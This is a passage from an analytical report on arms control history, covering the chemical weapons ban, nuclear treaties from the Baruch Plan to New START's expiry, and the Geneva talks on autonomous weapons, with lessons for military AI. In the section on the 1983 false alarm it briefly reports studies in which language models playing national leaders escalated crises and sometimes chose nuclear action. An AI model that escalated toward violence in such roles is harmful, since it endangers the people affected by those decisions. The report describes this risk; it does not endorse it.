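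Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in total, in July 2023, when the United States eliminated the last of its own. Russia had announced the end of its programme in 2017. Few other agreements have removed a class of weapons on this scale. But inspectors could confirm only the destruction of what states had declared. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, writes that the Russian government has since used nerve agents to poison political opponents. An assassin needs far less nerve agent than an army does, so dissidents lack the protection that soldiers get from the large quantities needed in war.

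### Violations in Syria

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, President Bashar al-Assad's forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 people, according to the Heritage Foundation (2019), an American think tank. Conventional weapons had already killed many times that number. Price observes that the gas attack brought outside powers to the point of acting, which more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not done. President Obama threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia. *Syria Hasn't Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes* (Mauroni, 2016) reports that the deal led to the destruction of 1,380 tonnes of chemicals.

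The attacks continued, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The sarin was evidence that Syria had kept something back or made more. Chlorine attacks were harder to prevent because inspectors could not take away a chemical that Syria needed to clean its water. In 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for gassing its own citizens.

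Devereaux attributes the attacks to Assad's weakness. Gas compared well with the barrels of explosives and scrap metal that his air force was dropping, especially against besieged civilians without masks. The taboo affected the consequences Assad faced, but those depended on other governments. An essay on War on the Rocks reviews lesser-known cases, including Turkey's suppression of the Dersim rebellion in the 1930s and the civil war in North Yemen in the 1960s, and finds international responses inconsistent. A state that is already isolated, as Assad's was, may have little more to lose by using gas.

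### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia's war on Ukraine is a test of the Convention, because both states are members and the front is mostly static. The evidence so far is of tear gas, which the Convention lets police use but prohibits as a method of warfare. This is partly because soldiers under attack cannot be sure that what they are breathing is harmless and may reply with something worse. Tear gas is also useful against soldiers in dugouts, because it forces them into the open.

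In its first report on the question, the OPCW (2024) stated that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS. Two laboratories had tested the samples separately. A second report (OPCW, 2025) gave similar results for grenades, soil and plants, and a third followed in June 2025. None of the reports identified who had used the gas. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes OPCW staff as saying their mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from".

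Russia and Ukraine blame each other. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used hazardous chemicals, and it denies using such grenades. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine, most recently over attacks in January and April 2026, as Aleshin (2026) reports on the Russian state site Vesti. Laboratory results support the finding that someone used CS at the front, but no OPCW report has confirmed the claims about chloropicrin.

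In November 2026 Ukraine submitted a 79-page report in which it blamed Russian troops for one of the tear gas attacks of 2024. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia hopes OPCW experts will come in 2027 to look at its own claims, according to Fenin (2026) in the newspaper *Izvestia*.

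Even by Ukraine's account, nobody has used sarin or mustard gas on the front, although trench warfare might seem to invite it. Ukraine has no chemical weapons, so fear of retaliation in kind can't explain this. A taboo might explain it, but so might the cost of rebuilding a stockpile that Russia says it has destroyed, or fear of losing the support of China and India. The Convention contributes to the cost of rebuilding, because a government that wants to return to gas has to restart production.

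### What carries over to AI

Devereaux's argument is discouraging for anyone who wants broad limits on military AI. Gas did little for a modern army, and a cheap mask stopped most of it. Software that guides a drone through jamming seems to give a large advantage, and the defences against it are neither cheap nor reliable. If states ban only what they can do without, they may agree to ban uses of AI that endanger their own forces, but probably not guidance software.

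The history of armies being unprepared to use gas is more hopeful, though mainly for weapons that armies have not yet adopted. Delegates in 1899 could agree to ban gas because nobody had it, and despite its failures, the ban later helped keep gas out of military plans. It is too late to do this for decision-support systems. Hegseth has ordered American forces to use AI in everything they do, whereas Germany neglected its newest gases and was left unable to deliver them. Autonomous weapons that hunt people are still rare, so an early ban on them might have a similar effect if states agreed on it before commanders came to depend on these weapons.

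Gas is also far easier to recognise than military AI. Soldiers know when they are under gas attack, and laboratories can find traces in the soil. That is why a promise not to use gas first could work for some states without inspectors. A promise not to be the first to use a certain kind of military AI would be hard to enforce by retaliation, because the victims of a strike can rarely tell whether software chose the target. Public revulsion would also be harder to rely on. Price thinks gas still shocks people because so few civilians have ever encountered it, but many people use AI every day.

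The history of chemical weapons diplomacy suggests that AI's civilian uses are a smaller obstacle to a treaty than they may seem. The experts of 1922 thought limits on production were unworkable because industry needed chlorine and phosgene, but the Convention got around this by banning a purpose instead of a substance. A treaty on AI could likewise leave image recognition legal but prohibit using it to select and attack people without a human decision. Syria's use of chlorine shows the limit of such a rule, which makes misuse illegal but leaves the means available.

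The Convention's inspections depend on counting physical material, which makes them the hardest part of the treaty to apply to military AI. An inspector can weigh a stockpile, watch it burn and notice 30 missing tonnes at an ink factory. Software can't be weighed, and a single hidden copy is enough to replace all the deleted ones. Even a government that honestly deleted a targeting program could not prove that it had kept no copy. A country that has destroyed its gas also needs months or years to make more, while a software update might let a drone that requires human approval today attack without it tomorrow.

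## Nuclear weapons from the American monopoly to the end of New START

On 6 August 1945, an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, opening the widest gap in military capability on record. A second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. Japan could neither stop the bombers nor retaliate in kind. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, whereas Germany's lead in gas after Ypres had lasted five months.

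In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, the historian Wellerstein (2020) notes that estimates of the deaths differ by a factor of about two. The low estimates, from the 1940s, are around 70,000 for Hiroshima and 40,000 for Nagasaki. The high ones, from a 1977 re-estimation, are around 140,000 and 70,000. This puts the total between about 110,000 and 210,000, most of them civilians. In his longer article, excerpted on the history site Bunk, Wellerstein finds no simple answer to which figures people should use.

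The atomic bombings of Japan fit the claim that armies are less restrained when the victim cannot retaliate, but Japan was already in that position before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In March 1945, American aircraft burned a large part of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Japan had no way to do the same to an American city.

### What the monopoly gained

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. Historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August each contributed to that decision.

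It is harder to find anything the United States gained from the monopoly after that. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, then came to support international control once he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe anyway, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May, probably more because an airlift had kept the city fed than because of the bomb.

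American officials also valued the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe, but the American military generally believed that the Soviets wanted to avoid a war anyway, so nobody can say how much the bomb deterred them. The American arsenal was smaller than most people imagined. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them.

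Several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union while the United States still had its monopoly, and someone who heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell speak recalled him arguing for the same thing. This is the temptation in the bargaining model, where a state that expects to lose its advantage does better by fighting now. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack: the public was tired of war, planners did not know where the Soviet atomic sites were, and a war would probably have let the Soviet army occupy much of Europe for at least a year.

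Officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and precision industry. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, were much closer in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The overconfidence may have helped prevent a war, but it also made officials less worried about an arms race and less willing to make concessions to avoid one.

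### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The offer began as a report for the State Department by experts including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory where the bomb was designed. They thought inspection alone would fail, because the material in a power plant can also go into a bomb and an inspector cannot see what a government intends to do with it. They proposed that an international authority own all uranium mines and run every plant that could be used to make bombs.

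This would have made inspectors' work much simpler, because any such plant not run by the authority would have been illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great head start if the system broke down.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, kept most of this but left more of the mining to private companies and added penalties. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the great powers could not veto. Baruch argued that speed mattered because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

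Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan that reversed the order of steps.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium everywhere, including the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic bombs |
| When American bombs go | After the system of control is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
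| If the process collapsed early | The United States has its bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and Soviet bomb research may continue in secret |

The last row shows why each side refused the other's order. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, compared the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Soviet leaders also feared that a survey would reveal targets for American bombers. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in return for a promise that nobody could check.

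Baruch spent much of the negotiations on the veto, a less important issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be a threat of war, which other countries could make whatever the Security Council decided. In late December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

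Better terms might have answered some of the Soviet objections. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the process. If the United States had offered to stop production on the day the survey began, it would have given up a good deal, since it had so few bombs, but it would have kept the ones it had. The Soviet Union would still have had to let foreigners search its territory, which Stalin opposed.

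Soviet documents contain one hint of flexibility. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. Holloway doubts this shows that Stalin wanted an agreement, because Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny the Americans a political victory. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up a Soviet bomb, and had understood that Truman would not give up the American one.

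Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed even with better terms and more competent diplomacy. That is probably right, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the few changes that might have made a difference. Parity would have made a bargain that treated both sides alike easier to find.

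### Treaties between equals

The American lead in nuclear weapons had largely disappeared by the time the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit them. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how each side then kept looking for new advantages, such as missiles with several warheads and better defences, until the resulting instability pushed both towards arms control.

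Large arsenals also made cheating less worthwhile. In the earlier example of inspection, secret cheating was worth 4, honest restraint 3 and detected cheating 2, so deterring a state from cheating required at least a one-half chance of detection. Those numbers suit 1946, when a few hidden bombs could have given a state a great advantage over a disarmed rival. If both sides have thousands of warheads, a hundred hidden ones change very little. Suppose that secret cheating is then worth only 3.2. With a chance of detection d, cheating is worth 2d + 3.2(1 − d) = 3.2 − 1.2d on average, so a one-sixth chance of detection is enough to make it no better than honest restraint. The required chance of detection therefore rises as arsenals approach zero, which makes verification harder.

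| Agreement, by year of signing | What it limited | How the parties checked it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, seismometers, satellites | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspection of civilian nuclear material | In force, though North Korea left |
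| First strategic arms agreements, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Limits on launchers lapsed; the United States left the treaty on defences in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections on site | Ended in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | Data exchanges, inspections, satellites | Expired in 2009 |
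| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers for each side | Data exchanges, inspections, satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The 1963 test ban covered only tests that its parties could detect from outside each other's territory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, while the Soviet Union offered three. The three countries settled for banning all tests except those underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads, because testing moved underground.

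The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses safeguards to check that non-nuclear members keep their commitment not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they measure there, put seals on containers and install cameras. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so an unexplained loss of that size is cause for alarm. The method works less well for undeclared plants. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme that it had run alongside its inspected sites, and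 the agency then asked members to accept wider inspections.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many governments that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. The five nuclear states in the treaty have done much less to keep their own promise to pursue disarmament, and the other members have long complained about this.

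The agreements of 1972 relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the agreements limited launchers. Both sides responded by putting more warheads on each missile. The treaty on missile defences was more successful. Defences could encourage a first strike, because a state able to shoot down most of a rival's missiles might think it could attack and survive the retaliation. Each side therefore agreed to stay vulnerable to reduce the temptation to strike first.

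The INF Treaty required much more openness. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Experts developed a detector that told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors could then identify a missile without opening it, which partly solved the old problem that a thorough inspection can expose military secrets.

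START and New START used a similar compromise to count warheads. Inspectors visited a base at short notice and chose a missile. The hosts then opened its nose to show the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but they stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

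The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. There are now about 12,000, including retired warheads waiting for dismantling, and the United States and Russia own close to nine-tenths of them. Treaties were only part of the reason for the decline. In 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, and neither side wanted to keep paying for or guarding so many weapons.

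### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack, so a first strike would have been suicidal. Deterrence explains why they avoided war with each other much better than it explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against opponents that had none.

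Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) follows American decisions from 1945 to the 1991 Gulf War and attributes much of this restraint to a taboo against using nuclear weapons. The taboo was weak at first. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By the Vietnam War, senior officials found the idea hard to raise, and in 1991 American leaders privately ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq.

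Officials also had practical reasons for restraint in some of these wars. A secret 1967 study by scientists advising the Pentagon found that small nuclear weapons would achieve little against troops scattered in the Vietnamese jungle, and that introducing them would be dangerous because American bases would be much better targets if the other side ever obtained Soviet or Chinese ones. This resembles Devereaux's argument about gas, that states give up weapons they don't need. But an official who considers a weapon unthinkable may be quick to accept a report that it is useless, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

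The taboo seems weaker among the public. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike. Their answers suggest that public opinion might not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb, although answering a survey is different from making a decision in a real war.

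Russia has not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none, although Russian officials have repeatedly hinted that it might. As with nerve gas, a taboo may explain this, but so may fear of how other governments would respond.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Deterrence and taboo restrain leaders who know what is happening, but they offer little protection against a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow wrongly reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed within minutes. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

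The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had been far from certain. Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rising missiles.

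Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But an officer with less experience of the system might have reported the warning as genuine, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide what to do.

The long period without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would have been about 10 percent. The record therefore suggests that the yearly risk was not very high, but it does not show whether the risk was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. At 1 percent a year, a war within a human lifetime is more likely than not.

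A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, like the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, would not have removed the danger in 1983, because a human was already in control and the danger came from the information he received. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that AI will make this problem worse by giving commanders less time and a list of responses that a program has chosen. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, unlike Petrov, trusted their machine. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but a later test of 12 others had similar results.

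### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Associated Press (2026), this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century. Russian President Vladimir Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the main limits for another year. The offer did not include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump called the proposal a good idea but never formally replied.

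On the day New START expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States wants a treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out and of which Russia has many more than the United States. The United States also wants to limit China's growing arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first.

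Both aims are reasonable, but pursuing them left the United States with no binding limits on Russia in the meantime. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. This restraint involves no binding agreement or inspections, and it could end quickly because both countries have spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned the Senate that Russia might load its warheads faster than the United States.

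The two governments have made little progress since then. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985.

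The declaration set no limits on weapons, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it gave no date for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found a small change in Xi's statement, which left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China ending its build-up, so China may have kept the condition in private.

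The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no arms control. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would be easier to verify than cuts because satellites can spot new silos and bombers, though they cannot detect extra warheads on old missiles. It would also hold China's arsenal at a fraction of the size of the American and Russian arsenals, which China has shown no sign of accepting.

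### What carries over to AI

Nuclear agreements, like the ban on chemical weapons, rely on physical things that inspectors can find and count. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can make. Missiles need silos, submarines or trucks, and a nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts can check such measurements independently, whereas researchers have no accepted way to determine what an AI model will do by examining it. The advanced chips that train and run the largest models may be the nearest counterpart to plutonium, but the guidance software in Ukraine's drones runs on ordinary chips.

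Governments also owned nearly everything that mattered in the early nuclear age. Baruch could propose international ownership of dangerous plants because there were few of them and almost no private industry to object. Today, private companies build the leading AI models and sell them to millions of civilian customers, so an international authority that took over all AI with military uses would have to run much of the software industry. Negotiators would also have to work much faster than they did on nuclear weapons. START took nine years to complete, as long as AI has taken to go from a research subject to a standard part of targeting.

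The nuclear taboo may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Everyone would know if a state used a nuclear weapon, and each year without such an attack makes the next one look more shocking. Armies already use AI every day, so a general taboo on it would have no record of restraint to build on. A taboo on one particular use, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, has a better chance because no state is known to do it and few would want to defend it.

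Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference that makes parity less useful for AI. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. They see no such point at which better AI stops being worth having. Two states with equal AI might therefore both keep racing, as Russia and Ukraine have done with drones.

The 1946 dispute over the order of steps could easily recur. A state that leads in military AI would want to inspect its rivals before giving anything up, while its rivals would want it to stop first. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, such as openness about military research. The Cold War offers some support for that approach. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders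 in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later.

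## The talks on autonomous weapons and responsible military AI

By November 2026, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years, longer than the United States and the Soviet Union took to complete START, but had not begun to negotiate a treaty. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI had produced only non-binding documents, and far fewer states endorsed the latest, in February 2026, than endorsed either of the first two.

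### The Geneva talks up to September 2026

The CCW, which dates from 1980, consists of general provisions and five protocols on particular weapons. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that joined it. The parties last banned a new type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, which armies did not yet rely on. Their most recent protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

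The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group has met since 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. The 2021 review conference failed to agree on any rules, notably because Russia and the United States objected, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

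In 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft while putting off their main disagreement.

The group then met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Much of the argument was over definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, according to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Without that word, new rules would more clearly cover weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment.

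On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a text by consensus. States agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. They also agreed that using one lawfully requires "control and human judgment", and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the American delegate calling the progress "tremendous" and the Austrian delegate complaining that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

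The deleted passages included requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable, that investigators be able to trace what a weapon did, and that lawyers review a weapon again after it is modified. These were among the most practical parts of the draft. An engineer can test whether a weapon behaves predictably, but "control and human judgment" could describe almost any arrangement if each state defines the phrase for itself. Brazil argued that the text fell short even of existing law, which already prohibits weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate or limit.

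### What governments said they wanted

At that September meeting, Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, because international humanitarian law already applies to weapons that use AI. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Russia is right that the law applies, but states interpret it differently, and a new protocol could settle some of those disagreements. Russia also has an interest in the outcome, since it has probably used an autonomous weapon, the V2U drone, in Ukraine.

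The United States did not reject an instrument outright. Its delegate said that experts needed several more years to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and suggested more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These are serious questions, because a software update can change what a drone can do. Norway replied that negotiators could settle them while writing the instrument. Jurist reported that by November the United States openly favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

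India's delegate said that countries "inhabit different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technologies or obstructing research. India wanted the group to continue deliberating. Israel stressed that the September text did not prejudge the legal form of any outcome, but gave no detailed argument against a treaty.

China's delegate said the least, supporting the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. In earlier papers to the group, China had offered to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined partly as weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

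Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Brazil and New Zealand called for negotiations. Austria argued that another round of discussion would resolve nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC's delegate told governments that the group's old mandate was finished. Among supporters of negotiations, Norway and Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding rules and guidelines, while Brazil wanted a binding protocol.

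Singapore made perhaps the best case for patience. It shared the hope for binding rules, but its delegate warned that a treaty without the states that build and use these weapons could hardly be effective. This is a strong argument against a treaty that the main powers would refuse to join, but it does less to justify further delay, because nothing in Russia's position suggested that it would be more willing to join in 2028.

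### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

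The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over whether the European Union could speak. According to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never formally adopted it or their rules of procedure. Delegates worked informally all week. Russia had used procedure this way before. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, recorded that a dispute over when non-governmental groups could speak took up nearly the whole first day of a CCW meeting in 2024.

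*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed, but the sequence of drafts still shows how the supporters of a treaty gave way.

| When | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty had lost |
|---|---|---|
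| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement that there would be negotiations or a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
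| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The commitment to a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any assurance that the instrument would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiations, and any mention of prohibitions |

On that Thursday, Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, where they reached their vague understanding about human involvement in military action. The understanding did not visibly help the talks in Geneva. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the other delegations had stopped insisting on a treaty. The session ended just before five in the morning, according to a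 Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The change of verb matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention. The more serious losses are that the group in Geneva does not know whether it is writing a treaty and has no instruction to prohibit anything.

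### What the mandate requires

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. No government has to change a weapon, pause a programme or accept the draft, and the parties have not committed to any further steps if the group fails to agree.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The mandate goes a little beyond the one from 2023, because the group now has to produce an instrument rather than a list of possible elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, praised the result but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reported. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

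Russia had power over the wording because CCW parties decide by consensus instead of voting. The president asks whether anyone objects to a text, and any one of the 128 parties can block it by objecting. If each party were 99 percent likely to accept a draft and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 percent. The actual odds are usually better because governments follow their allies.

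The rule also hides how strongly other states object. If Russia is certain to refuse, a government that dislikes the text can stay quiet and avoid the blame, so it is hard to tell whether the United States would have blocked negotiations on its own.

Russia could have let other states write a protocol and then declined to join it. Instead it fought hard over a single verb, which suggests it expected a treaty to cause it trouble even if it stayed out, for instance by making its weapons look illegitimate or other countries reluctant to supply parts. Many governments still value consensus because it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Those powers attend partly because other states can't outvote them.

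### Votes in the General Assembly

Non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons pass by very large margins in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The votes below are from the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

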